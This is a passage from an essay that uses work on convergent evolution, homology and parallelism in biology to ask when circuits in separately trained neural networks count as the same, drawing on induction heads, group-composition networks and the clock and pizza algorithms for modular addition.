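Even when we can reliably predict a trait from convergent evolution, we may learn little about how it works inside. The philosopher Paul Griffiths, in *Evo-Devo Meets the Mind*, argues that analogous traits, which share a function but not an ancestor, are similar only on the surface: "The deeper you dig the more things diverge." He says homologous traits tend to share their underlying mechanisms even when their functions have changed.

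Griffiths considers two animals that independently evolved ways to tell predators from harmless noise. An animal that reacts to every rustle loses feeding time, and one that ignores them all risks being eaten. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of such trade-offs, gives the best policy for each situation. For example, an animal should accept a higher risk of missing a predator when it is doing something more valuable. A biologist can expect both animals to come close to this policy, but learns almost nothing about the computations that produce it, and even less about the neurons that carry them out.

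Fear in humans and chimpanzees is homologous, so Griffiths expects very similar brain structures to process danger in both. He points out that the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux based his widely accepted account of human fear largely on research in rats, which are much more distantly related to humans than chimpanzees are.

Currie gives two reasons why convergent similarities might be shallow. Ancestry determines which forms are available for selection. Selection then favors whatever does the job, and many mechanisms may do it equally well. He expects exceptions, and Griffiths acknowledges an important one. If only one set of computations could perform a function, and only one neural architecture could run those computations, a shared function would imply a shared mechanism. Griffiths thinks these conditions are highly implausible for most psychological functions.

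Homologous mechanisms also diverge, as the circadian clocks of flies and mammals did. Griffiths claims only that inference from homology is more reliable about mechanisms than inference from analogy, not that it is certain. His argument therefore allows inferences about mechanisms from convergence, provided there are few ways to do the job.

### The grain problem

Whether two traits have converged also depends on how finely one describes them. *Convergence, contingency & morphospace* (Currie 2012), a review of George McGhee's book on convergent evolution, uses vultures as an example. The vultures of Europe, Asia and Africa belong to the same family as hawks and eagles, while those of the Americas belong to another family, which Currie places closer to storks, though biologists dispute the classification. Their common ancestor was nothing like a vulture, but both groups have bald heads, hooked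 beaks and acidic stomachs that protect them from the bacteria in rotting meat, and both soar while looking for food.

Old World and New World vultures differ in their finer details. According to Currie, Old World vultures find food almost entirely by sight and have talons, while New World vultures find it by smell and have spindly legs like a stork's. The palm-nut vulture of Africa eats no carrion.

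McGhee describes some convergences more loosely. He calls hyenas and carrion beetles "ecological equivalents" because both seek out and eat dead animals. Currie objects that such a category predicts very little. It suggests that where there is a steady supply of dead flesh, something will evolve to eat it, which few people would doubt. Loose categories also make convergence seem more common than it is, because almost any two species have converged on something if the description is broad enough. This matters because McGhee uses the frequency of convergence to argue that evolution is predictable.

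Currie calls this the grain problem. It concerns whether a similarity was worth counting in the first place, whereas Griffiths's objection concerns what happens when biologists look more closely at a real similarity. An obvious remedy is to choose a level of description before counting cases and keep to it, but Currie thinks it is far from clear how biologists should choose the right level.

He admits that his criticism probably goes too far, and he does not conclude that convergence is unimportant. He suggests that molecular cases are less vulnerable to the criticism because evolution has fairly few options when it works with the same chemical building blocks.

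### Gene circuits in bacteria and yeast

*Convergent evolution of gene circuits* (Conant and Wagner, 2003) tested for convergence using a description that is hard to apply loosely. The study examined how genes control one another in the bacterium *E. coli* and in baker's yeast. Cells make proteins called regulators, which attach to DNA near a gene and turn its activity up or down. Because genes also encode the regulators, biologists can draw the whole system as a network of arrows from gene to gene.

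Certain small patterns appear many times in these networks. In a feed-forward loop, gene A regulates gene B, and both regulate gene C. In a bi-fan, two regulators both control the same two genes. Cells often duplicate genes by accident, so the loops in one species could be copies of a few ancestral loops. They could also have formed separately, from unrelated genes.

To find out which, Conant and Wagner compared circuits of the same type within each species, position by position. They counted two feed-forward loops as copies only if all three pairs of corresponding genes had similar enough sequences to be duplicates. They then sorted the circuits into families with a common ancestor. For $n$ circuits in $C$ families, their index of common ancestry is

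$$A = 1 - \frac{C}{n}$$

The index is 0 if every circuit had its own origin and approaches 1 if all of them descend from a single circuit.

| Species | Pattern | Circuits | Families | Index $A$ | Largest family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Feed-forward loop | 11 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| *E. coli* | Bi-fan | 27 | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| Yeast | Feed-forward loop | 48 | 44 | 0.082 | 5 |
| Yeast | Bi-fan | 542 | 435 | 0.197 | 49 |
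| Yeast | Two regulators sharing a set of genes | 176 | 168 | 0.045 | 5 |
| Yeast | Regulatory chain of three | 33 | 33 | 0 | 1 |

Of the 18 patterns they studied in yeast, 15 showed no sign of copying. The other three showed some, but because yeast has many duplicate genes, some circuits will look related by chance. For bi-fans, the observed index was 0.197 and the chance average was 0.135, a difference within the range expected by chance ($P = 0.18$). The strongest hint of copying was a family of five feed-forward loops ($P = 0.05$). This hint disappeared when the researchers applied their strictest standard for which regulatory links were real. Even without that standard, 43 of the 48 feed-forward loops had separate origins.

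Conant and Wagner concluded that the patterns evolved repeatedly because they are good designs. They suggested that a feed-forward loop can filter out brief signals. Suppose A switches on B, and C needs both A and B. A brief burst of A ends before enough B has built up, so C stays off. If A persists, C switches on, then shuts down quickly once A is gone.

Hahn, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Davis, told Genome Biology (2004) that the same patterns occur in *E. coli* and yeast but consist of different genes. Parts of the wiring may differ as well. The yeast data came from experiments that record where regulators attach to DNA, not whether they turn genes up or down. A loop in which B switches C off would not filter out brief signals in the way described above.

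Teichmann and Babu, who looked for related genes in the networks of the same two species, give gene duplication a larger role. Holding's *Copies key for gene networks* reports their estimate that duplication followed by divergence could account for up to 90% of regulatory interactions. *Horizontal gene transfer and the evolution of transcriptional regulation in Escherichia coli* attributes only 5% to 8% to duplication and another 6% to 9% to convergence. It counted only duplications within the *E. coli* lineage, which may explain some of the gap, and its percentages for both duplication and convergence should rise as biologists map more of the network.

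Ward and Thornton (2007), in *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity*, used the duplication of an entire genome in an ancestor of yeast, about 100 million years ago, to study how network motifs formed. They concluded that feed-forward loops and bi-fans arose both by the duplication of regulators and by the rewiring of connections under selection. These findings do not necessarily contradict Conant and Wagner's, because a cell can duplicate one regulator, which keeps some of its old connections and gains new ones, without copying a whole circuit. Still, the "independent" loops probably inherited some of their parts.

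The evidence that selection explains the patterns is weaker than the evidence that they arose many times. *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs* (Mazurie, Bottani and Vergassola, 2005) compared species and found no immediate functional or evolutionary counterpart to the abundance of certain patterns in yeast. Losos warns that similar features can arise repeatedly without selection when only a few variants are possible. Regulators attach to short stretches of DNA, so new connections form easily, and small patterns may sometimes form just because there are few ways to connect three or four genes.

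### Bird and mammal brains

Brain circuits are closer to the ones that interpretability researchers study. In mammals, three connected groups of neurons process sensory information in the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain. The first group receives signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, the second integrates them, and the third sends the result to other parts of the brain. Birds and reptiles have no neocortex, but they have a similar circuit in the pallium, the region of the brain from which the mammalian neocortex also develops. The last common ancestor of mammals, birds and reptiles lived about 320 million years ago, and biologists have long disputed whether it already had the circuit.

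In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied how the pallium develops. They injected chick embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, which labeled neurons born around that time. Groups of five to nine chicks were injected early, midway or late in the period when the pallium forms its neurons. The researchers compared the results with the known order in which neurons form in mice, studied geckos as well, and measured which genes were active in individual cells.

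Biologists have proposed two regions of the bird brain as counterparts of the neocortex, and neither forms its neurons in the same order as the mouse neocortex. In the dorsal ventricular ridge, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first. In mice, other neurons form before these, and the last to form become integrators. In the corresponding part of the ridge, the last neurons to form do not join the sensory circuit. The chick's other region, the hyperpallium, follows a third sequence. Geckos have two circuits, one that forms in the mammalian order and one that forms in the same order as a bird's ridge.

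The ridge and the neocortex also get their excitatory neurons, which stimulate other neurons, from different parts of the embryonic pallium, the ventral part for the ridge and the dorsal part for the neocortex. These neurons mature into mostly different types in chicks and mice. Inhibitory neurons, which quiet other neurons, are much more alike in the two species, although one class occurs throughout the mouse's cortex but almost only in the input area of the chick's ridge.

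The team concluded that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately. Their mathematical models suggest that similar functional demands shaped the components in both groups. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms*, Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compared the result to the wings of birds and bats.

That conclusion depends partly on what counts as homology. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that homologous circuits must develop along a conserved path. By that standard, newts' fingers would not be homologous to those of mice. A critic could accept every observation in the study and still hold that the ancestor had a simple three-station circuit, which its descendants came to build differently. That account would explain the difference in timing more easily than the difference in embryonic origin, because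 the regions of the embryonic pallium are very old and stable.

The two brains are not entirely independent, since their inhibitory neurons look inherited from a common ancestor. Labroots (2025), reporting on this study and another by Zaremba and colleagues, notes that some bird neurons also resemble mammalian ones in the claustrum and hippocampus, and that such cells may be ancient. If the team is right about the circuit, birds and mammals arrived at the same three-station layout using some old cell types and many new ones.

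### How much detail convergence can carry

In both cases the similarity extended beyond function to organization. Bacteria and yeast share wiring patterns, and birds and mammals share a sequence of processing stations, although the parts and the way each organism builds them differ. Convergence can therefore support predictions about how a mechanism is organized as well as what it does, but how far those predictions hold depends on how many designs would work.

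A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose that a problem has several workable designs, and that a studied lineage ends up with design $i$ with probability $p_i$, while the target ends up with it with probability $q_i$. If the two evolve independently, the probability that they have the same design is

$$P(\text{match}) = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

If only one design works and two lineages can both reach it, the probability that they evolve the same design is 1. If ten designs are equally likely in both, it is one in ten. A design can also be likely in one lineage and unlikely in the other. A cat-like skull may be likely for a placental predator that strangles its prey, but if its probability for a marsupial is close to zero, finding one in cats gives us almost no reason to expect one in marsupials.

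A more detailed description can split each design into several, which can lower the probability of a match but never raise it. If only one wiring pattern works but fifty equally likely sets of genes could form it, the probability of a match is 1 for the wiring alone and 0.02 for the wiring and genes together. Merging every design into a single category, such as "eats carrion", always gives a probability of 1, but the prediction then gives almost no information. A useful convergent inference uses the most detailed description that still leaves only a few possible designs.

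The same applies to induction heads. GPT-2 seems to have more than one arrangement of heads for copying from earlier text, so a shared task is better evidence that another network will copy than that it will use a particular arrangement.

Physical constraints often leave few workable designs. Currie notes that there are only so many ways to make a working wing out of feathers, so aerodynamics supports some general predictions about the wings of large soaring birds, though many wing shapes would still fly. He is much less optimistic about predicting traits whose usefulness depends on other organisms. Camouflage requires something to hide from, and a cheetah's speed is worth having only where there is fast prey, so we cannot predict either trait from the physical environment alone.

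Some molecular problems seem to have very few workable solutions. Conant and Wagner mention the antifreeze proteins of Antarctic fish and northern cod, which independently evolved similar amino acid sequences. But they think convergence is probably rare in protein sequences, so such cases are a poor guide to what usually happens.

The organism, as well as the problem, can limit the options. Each position in a DNA sequence has only four possible states, so distantly related species will often acquire the same change by chance. Losos describes similar limits in development, where lineages that build their bodies in the same way tend to produce the same variants. Biologists can use this kind of repetition to make predictions, but only about organisms that share these limits, whatever environment they live in.

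## Parallel evolution: separate origins from shared starting materials

Some salamander lineages independently went from five toes to four. Their common ancestor had five toes, but they all inherited the same way of building a foot in the embryo, which made the same change likely in each lineage. Biologists call it parallelism when lineages separately evolve similar traits from the same inherited developmental resources. In convergence, the lineages begin from different starting points. Parallelism thus depends on both descent and a shared problem. The same may be true of circuits in separately trained transformers, which share an architecture but not their learned weights.

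Sticklebacks are a clear example of parallel evolution. These small fish have repeatedly evolved reduced pelvic armor in isolated glacial lakes. Powell and Mariscal (2015) explain in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* that selection produced this change by switching off the same inherited gene, *Pitx1*, which controls how the pelvic fins develop.

Currie imagines two ways in which the cat's gap between molars and front teeth might have evolved more than once. In the first, a marsupial overcomes its developmental constraints and evolves the gap for clamping throats. In the second, the common ancestor of cats lacked the gap, and several cat lineages evolved it separately in similar ways. Both count as homoplasy on the taxic account, but the marsupial would be evidence about throat clamps in general, whereas the evidence from the cat lineages would mostly be limited to cats.

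### Homology, homoplasy or something in between

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould used "parallelism" for cases where a trait is not homologous but the developmental mechanisms that produce it are. One of his examples was the maxilliped, a feeding limb that crustaceans have repeatedly evolved from their front walking legs through the same inherited pathways.

Brian Hall thinks there is a continuum from ordinary homology to parallelism, passing through vestiges (shrunken remnants of an ancestral trait) and atavisms (ancestral traits that reappear in a few individuals). He places only convergence clearly outside it.

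Ramsey and Peterson (2012), in *Sameness in Biology*, reject the continuum and classify parallelisms as homologies. They distinguish three levels in an organism: genes, the developmental modules that use them, and the finished traits. Two organisms share a homologous trait if the same trait is present in every organism along the line of descent that connects them. If the trait is missing somewhere along that line, it can still be homologous through continuity at the next level down. A trait that two lineages evolved separately is therefore homologous if the module that builds it was present in every organism along the line.

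Some gaps in a trait's ancestry clearly should not rule out homology, even if the rule sounds lax. The workers of some ant species farm fungus but are sterile, so no worker descends from another. If homology required every ancestor to have the trait, the farming of two related ant species could never be homologous. The ants inherit the developmental capacity to become farming workers, and Ramsey and Peterson think that is enough for homology.

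Currie prefers to keep homology and homoplasy apart because inferences from them need different evidence. For example, knowing that two stickleback populations have the same *Pitx1* gene and the same way of building a pelvis is not enough to tell whether either has lost its armor. A biologist also has to know whether they live where selection favors the loss. Calling the reduced armor homologous may be reasonable as a classification, but it invites people to expect the trait in every relative.

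Others have tried to draw a clean boundary between parallelism and convergence. Pearce (2012), in *Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution*, argues that two such attempts fail, and *What is parallelism?* reviews four criteria and finds problems with all of them. Pearce accepts gray areas and keeps a clarified version of Gould's account. I think this is the most useful position for anyone trying to generalize, since starting points can be more or less alike. It leaves open how specific "the same development" has to be, because the phrase could mean the same mutation, the same gene or just the same general pathway.

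### Why the *Anolis* lizards fail as a test

Gould thought that if the "tape of life" were rewound and played again, a small change early on would lead to very different animals. Powell and Mariscal call this view the radical contingency thesis. Critics reply that unrelated lineages keep evolving the same traits, and that these cases amount to many replays of the tape.

Powell and Mariscal object that repetition shows an outcome to be robust (likely to occur from many starting points) only if the outcome arose independently each time. Even Gould's view predicts some repetition, because if chance events long ago fixed how a group of organisms builds its bodies, its members will tend to solve similar problems in similar ways, so the same solutions will appear repeatedly within the group and perhaps nowhere else.

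Their main example is the *Anolis* lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. On each island the lizards diversified into ecomorphs, types suited to particular habitats. Species that run on tree trunks tend to have long legs, and species that perch on twigs have short ones. There are six ecomorphs, though Jamaica and Puerto Rico do not have all of them. The philosopher John Beatty and Losos's team both took the lizards as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal reply that although the sea separated the lizards, their development was nearly the same on every island at the start. The lizards therefore cannot show whether the ecomorphs would have evolved from a different kind of animal.

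Later measurements suggest that evolution on different islands was only partly parallel. Feiner, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Plasticity and evolutionary convergence in the locomotor skeleton*, measured 132 features of the shoulders, hips and limbs in 95 species. For each pair of ecomorphs, they compared the direction of the difference on one island with its direction on another. An angle of 0° would mean that the ecomorphs had diverged in the same direction on both islands, and 90° that the directions were unrelated. The average was 54°. Of 53 comparisons, 52 were significantly below 90°, but only five were indistinguishable from 0°.

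The team also tested one way shared development could have produced the match. Bones respond to mechanical stress, so lizards in similar habitats might grow similar skeletons without any genetic change, and evolution might then have followed the same path. The team raised males of two species on broad or narrow surfaces. Their skeletons responded, but not in the direction the corresponding ecomorphs had evolved.

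In *A highly conserved ontogenetic limb allometry and its evolutionary significance* (2021), Feiner, Jackson and colleagues tested whether a growth pattern shared by embryos had steered limb evolution. In embryos of 15 species, the long bones grew faster than the bones of the feet and toes. If this had steered evolution, adult limbs should vary between species in the same pattern, but across 267 species they did not. The researchers suspect that the important changes happen earlier, when the limb first forms.

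These results weaken two explanations based on shared development, but the islands are still not independent cases. All the lizards started with the same kind of limb, and the 2020 study suggests that their skeletons may have evolved among forms that genetic change could easily produce.

### Specificity, independence and scope

Powell and Mariscal call a recurrence a Gouldian repetition if it results from selection acting on inherited development that could easily have been different, and a true convergence otherwise. This distinction does not quite match the usual one between parallelism and convergence. For example, the hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA molecule that cuts itself, has evolved many times, possibly because of a built-in bias in how genetic sequences produce structures. Such a bias need not be an accident of one lineage's history, so the ribozyme may be a true convergence even if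 selection contributed little.

Recurrences can be graded by specificity, independence and scope. Specificity is the number of respects in which the traits match, so blubber is more specific than insulation. A vague trait recurs easily, so its recurrence is weak evidence against Gould's view that evolution would turn out differently if replayed. Gould would have agreed that fast swimmers tend to be streamlined. Squid are streamlined too, but otherwise look little like dolphins. The full dolphin-like body has evolved only among vertebrates, so it may depend on the vertebrate body plan.

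Origins of a trait are independent to the degree that they did not rely on the same inherited developmental mechanisms. Researchers can test this most directly by disabling a gene in each lineage and seeing what it contributes to the trait. Insects have evolved eardrum-like organs more than 20 times, but the structurally similar vertebrate ear is better evidence of robustness because it develops through very different mechanisms.

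The scope of an evolutionary outcome is how common its necessary conditions are. Flowers have evolved shapes suited to beetle pollination more than 20 times, and insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times. These outcomes depend on beetles and ants, which might never have existed. Vessels that carry water have evolved far fewer times, but they depend on the physics of water, which is the same everywhere.

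A toy calculation shows why the number of lineages matters so little. Suppose one hypothesis is that a trait evolves wherever selection favors it, and a second is that it does so only in groups of animals that inherited a certain peculiarity of development, which one group in ten has. A biologist picks a group at random and finds that the trait evolved in all 20 lineages where selection favored it. This result is certain under the first hypothesis and has a probability of one in ten under the second, so it favors the first by 10 to 1. The ratio would be the same with 200 lineages, because the lineages in a group either all have the peculiarity or all lack it. Finding that the trait evolved in one lineage where selection favored it from each of three groups whose development is independent would favor the first hypothesis by $10^3$, or 1,000 to 1.

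Biologists rarely pick groups at random, and they notice successes more readily than failures. Powell and Mariscal acknowledge that most lineages with eyespots, simple patches of light-sensitive cells, never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. They argue that a few independent successes are still enough to cast doubt on Gould's claim that such outcomes would almost never recur. That is a reasonable reply to Gould, but for predicting whether an unstudied species with eyespots has a lens, the failures matter as much as the successes.

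### Species are not separate data points

One has to count a trait's origins before asking whether they were independent, and counting species can badly overstate their number. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein made this point in "Phylogenies and the Comparative Method" (1985).

Suppose a biologist studies 40 species of rodent. All 20 desert species hop, and all 20 forest species run. If each species were an independent data point, a match this perfect would arise by chance less than once in 100 billion trials. But perhaps the desert species all descend from one hopping desert ancestor, and the forest species from one running forest ancestor. Then the biologist has only two independent data points, and hopping may have nothing to do with deserts.

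For a trait that varies continuously, such as leg length, there is a simple way to put a number on the problem. If the trait drifts at random and any two species in a group have a correlation of $\rho$ because of their shared history, then $n$ species carry as much information about the group's average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent species. With $\rho = 0.9$, 20 species are worth 1.10 independent ones, and 200 species are worth 1.11.

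Felsenstein's remedy was to compare differences between relatives. If species A and B are each other's closest relatives, and so are C and D, then the difference between A and B arose after those two split, separately from the difference between C and D. Comparing one pair with the other gives a third comparison, so four species provide three independent comparisons in which biologists can check whether leg length and habitat changed together.

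The lizard researchers made a related correction in 2020, when they tested whether the species in each ecomorph were more alike than their relatedness would predict. Across the whole set of skeletal features, the species showed no statistically significant excess similarity, although every ecomorph had a few features that had converged strongly.

Corrections of this kind deal with traits that species inherited. They do not remove the problem Powell and Mariscal raise, because parallel traits do have separate origins. A biologist could count each origin of an ecomorph correctly and still have evidence from only one kind of starting point.

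### Deep homology

Biologists rarely know enough about development to compare starting points directly, so they often use distance on the family tree instead. Two species of the same genus probably build their bodies in more similar ways than an insect and a mammal do. Powell and Mariscal call this the taxonomy heuristic and warn that it can fail because of deep homology, in which very distant relatives use the same ancient genes to build traits that their common ancestor lacked.

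The standard example is *Pax-6*, a gene that helps trigger eye development in both insects and vertebrates. Mutations in it can leave humans without irises and give mice abnormally small eyes, and mutations in the fly's version disrupt the fly's eyes. Yet the last common ancestor of flies and humans had nothing like either animal's eye. Ramsey and Peterson do not count such eyes as homologous, because only the genes, which are two levels below the trait, are continuous.

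Someone who relied on distance alone would treat the eyes of flies and mice as fully independent, which they are not. Powell and Mariscal nevertheless think that complex eyes are probably a true convergence. Experiments on the gene indicate that *Pax-6* does not determine the particular features, such as the arrangement of lens and retina, that make two eyes similar. *Reading the Book of Life*, a dissertation on contingency and convergence, makes a similar separation using the idea of screening off. A cause $A$ screens off an earlier cause $B$ from an effect $E$ if

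$$P(E \mid A, B) = P(E \mid A)$$

Once we know about $A$, learning about $B$ tells us nothing more about $E$. If the later steps of development fix the form of an eye, which gene started them makes no difference to that form.

This answers the worry about the form of eyes better than the worry about how often they evolve. Gould argued that inherited pathways can make it much easier for distant lineages to evolve similar traits, and an inherited switch for light-sensitive tissue might make eyes easier to evolve without determining the shape of the lens. The light-sensitive cells themselves may also have a single origin. Powell and Mariscal therefore conclude only that complex eyes are robust given such cells, and leave open whether the cells would evolve again.

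The heuristic can also fail in the other direction. *Distinct Genes with Similar Functions Underlie Convergent Evolution in Myotis Bat Ecomorphs* (2024) examined bats of a single genus that had repeatedly evolved the same ways of hunting, such as catching insects in the air or trawling for prey over water. As the title indicates, different genes with similar functions were behind the similar forms, although the family tree would probably have led one to expect the same genes.

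## When two circuits count as the same

*Myotis* bats that hunt in similar ways have similar bodies, but different genes produce them. Whether evolution repeated itself therefore depends on whether one compares the bats' bodies or their genes. Claims that a circuit recurs across neural networks are ambiguous in the same way.

Suppose someone claims that every transformer trained on text contains the induction circuit, and gives the shared architecture as the warrant. A researcher then finds heads in a new transformer that continue repeated sequences by looking up a position instead of matching on a shifted key, the second mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2. The claim is correct if "the induction circuit" means any heads that continue repeated sequences, and incorrect if it means heads that match on a shifted key. Until the person making the claim says which they mean,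 they can accept either mechanism as support, so finding one or the other cannot test the warrant.

### Behavior, algorithm and implementation

The coarsest useful description of a circuit is its input-output behavior. By this description, an induction circuit is anything that correctly continues a repeated random sequence.

The algorithm is the series of steps that produces the behavior. For induction, it could either match the current token against records of preceding tokens or find the position of the earlier copy and add one. Both methods give the same answer on a repeated sequence.

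The implementation is the particular set of components and weights that carries out the steps. For example, the fourth head of layer 2 might write the records to certain directions in the residual stream, and the seventh head of layer 5 might read them from those directions.

Networks that match in implementation also match in algorithm, and networks that match in algorithm also match in behavior, but neither implication holds in reverse. A state-space model such as Mamba has no attention heads, so its mechanism for induction could match a transformer's in behavior and perhaps in algorithm, but not in components.

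The middle grain is the hardest to pin down, because one network can fit several algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple true-or-false functions so they could list every candidate explanation. In every case they found several circuits that reproduced a network's behavior, and several algorithms that passed the usual causal tests. Two research teams could therefore attribute different algorithms to the same network without either making a mistake. For a related reason, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use the word "interpretation" instead of "algorithm". An interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and they found that definitions of sameness without such a level have absurd consequences.

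### Trott's five axes

Trott proposes five axes along which circuits in different models might correspond, and gives a template claim for each. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers match cell types by their function, gene expression, timing and wiring even though individual nervous systems vary greatly. The table fills in the templates for induction heads, and its numbers are only examples.

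| Axis | What has to correspond | Sample claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job | All of these models have heads that continue repeated sequences |
| Developmental | When the circuit forms in training | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens in each model |
| Positional | Where it sits, by layer number or by relative depth | The heads are halfway through the layers in each model |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | The heads read from a previous-token head in an earlier layer |
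| Configurational | Its place in the space of possible weights or activations | The heads' weights fall in the same region of weight space |

Trott treats shared function as the minimal standard for calling two circuits the same, and thinks induction heads satisfy all the axes except perhaps the configurational one. But the relational match holds partly by definition. If researchers define an induction circuit as an induction head plus a previous-token head, every induction circuit they find will have a previous-token head. The match is an empirical finding only if they first identify induction heads by their behavior and then check what feeds into them.

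The functional axis corresponds to behavior, the relational axis to part of the algorithm, and the positional and configurational axes to implementation. The developmental axis describes how a circuit formed, and two circuits can form at the same time but work differently. In Trott's own measurements, timing was more consistent across random seeds than position was.

### How anatomists recognize the same organ

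Anatomists needed rules for deciding when two organs were the same long before they could explain the sameness by ancestry. In the early nineteenth century, the French anatomist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire argued that the shape and function of a part matter less than its connections to other parts. Brigandt explains in *Homology* that a bone may change shape between species but usually stays next to the same bones, and that the same nerves supply the same muscles. Geoffroy used this principle to argue that fish have the wishbone, which anatomists had thought only birds had.

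The zoologist Adolf Remane put homology at the core of a 1952 book, as Richter (2016) notes. Biologists associate him with three criteria for homology: relative position, special quality (distinctive structural detail) and a series of intermediate forms.

Position carries over to networks only partly. Layers run in order, so a head can be early or late. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because the layer adds up its heads' outputs and swapping two heads doesn't change the network's results. Position can also mislead botanists. *Fundamentals of Plant Morphology and Plant Evo-Devo (Evolutionary Developmental Morphology)* (Sattler and Rutishauser, 2022) describes watercress roots that grow in the angle between leaf and stem, where side shoots normally form. Botanists recognize them as roots by their special quality.

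Comparing circuits by their connections carries over to neural networks better than comparing them by gene activity. Faunes, Botelho and colleagues (2015) argue in *On the hodological criterion for homology* that biologists should compare organisms at the level at which they define the trait. The neocortex is defined by its relations with other groups of neurons, so they think wiring should count for more than gene activity in identifying its counterpart in birds. They also separate the question of whether two structures are the same from why they are, so on their account two brain circuits could be the same even if they evolved in parallel. Interpretability researchers need that separation too, since they have to establish that two circuits match before asking whether inheritance, architecture or data caused the match.

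Every head in a transformer can read the output of every head in earlier layers, so the existence of a connection means little, and researchers have to measure how strongly one head's output affects another.

Matching parts by their connections also risks circularity. *Evolution of neuronal anatomy and circuitry in two highly divergent nematode species* matched 12 types of sensory neuron between two worms by several features, including cell position, the paths of their fibers and their connections to the next layer of neurons. The match should therefore have favored similar wiring, yet the study found that the connections were only modestly conserved.

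The criterion of special quality also has a counterpart in networks, such as the weight matrix that favors identical tokens in a shifted-key induction head. In biology, a complicated shared detail suggests common ancestry because it is unlikely to have evolved twice. This inference fails for networks, since training can build the same detail repeatedly from random weights.

Intermediate forms are the least reliable guide to whether two circuits are the same. Sattler and Rutishauser illustrate the problem with four forms whose traits are *abc*, *bcd*, *cde* and *def*. Each form shares two traits with the next, but the first and last share none. Interpretability researchers can build intermediate networks at will, so they can easily produce such a chain.

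None of the classical criteria requires the two parts to have the same job, whereas Trott starts from function. In the sea slug *Tritonia diomedea*, a neuron called C2 helps generate swimming movements, but some related species don't swim. So Lillvis, Gunaratne and Katz (2012), in *Neurochemical and Neuroanatomical Identification of Central Pattern Generator Neuron Homologues*, looked for C2 by the white color and position of its cell body, the path of its axon and its chemical markers. Judging by function alone would miss C2 in a slug that doesn't swim, and it would also miss an attention head that kept its wiring through further training but took on a different job.

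### Weak and strong universality

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) divide the universality hypothesis into two versions. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that the models share underlying principles, but that each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The two versions make predictions at different levels of detail, so the same networks can support one and contradict the other.

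To compare them, the team trained small networks on group composition. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, and performing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the 120. The networks received two elements of a group, $a$ and $b$, and had to produce their combination, $ab$.

Mathematicians can represent a group by assigning each element a matrix $\rho$ so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their product. Most groups have several such representations, of different sizes. The algorithm the team found in its networks uses these representations in three steps.

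1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.
3. Score every candidate answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$.

The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when $c = ab$.

Chughtai and colleagues studied seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds for each, and concluded that every network used a version of this algorithm. The networks differed in which representations they used. When the team trained 50 networks on rearrangements of five objects, changing only the seed, most learned two representations, typically a simple one that assigns each rearrangement $+1$ or $-1$ and another made of $4 \times 4$ matrices. Others learned more, or different ones. The networks consistently learned the simple representation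 early in training, but they did not learn the rest in a strict order of size. Transformers learned fewer representations than networks without attention, despite having more parameters. The team took these results as strong evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Even the weak version depends on how researchers interpret the networks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. It relied on cosets, which are blocks of elements comparable to the numbers that leave the same remainder. McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the claim that a single algorithm of the Chughtai type covers all the groups.

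### Clock and pizza

Addition on a clock face is another group operation, and the one researchers have studied most closely. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, which mathematicians write as $9 + 5 \equiv 2 \pmod{12}$.

Many networks trained on such sums place the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers the spacing is 30°, so 9 sits at 270° and 5 at 150°. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, so 9 is the point $(0, -1)$ and 5 is the point $(-0.87, 0.5)$.

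The clock algorithm adds the angles. Here, 270° plus 150° is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the angle of 2. The network can do this by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b = 0 - (-1)(0.5) = 0.5$$

$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b = (-1)(-0.87) + 0 = 0.87$$

The point $(0.5, 0.87)$ lies on the circle at 60°, where 2 sits.

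The pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers, $(-0.43, -0.25)$, which lies inside the circle at 210°. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the same line through the center, from 30° to 210°. The midpoint for $1 + 1$ is at the 30° end, and the midpoint for $9 + 5$ is on the other side of the center. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, and the network only has to find which slices contain the midpoint.

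A network can do that with absolute values and no multiplication. For $9 + 5$, the simplest method subtracts the absolute value of the midpoint's second coordinate from that of its first, giving $0.43 - 0.25 = 0.18$. It then does the same with the midpoint turned by 45°, giving 0.35. The point $(0.18, 0.35)$ lies at about 63°, and the nearest answer is 2.

The two algorithms score a candidate answer $c$ almost identically:

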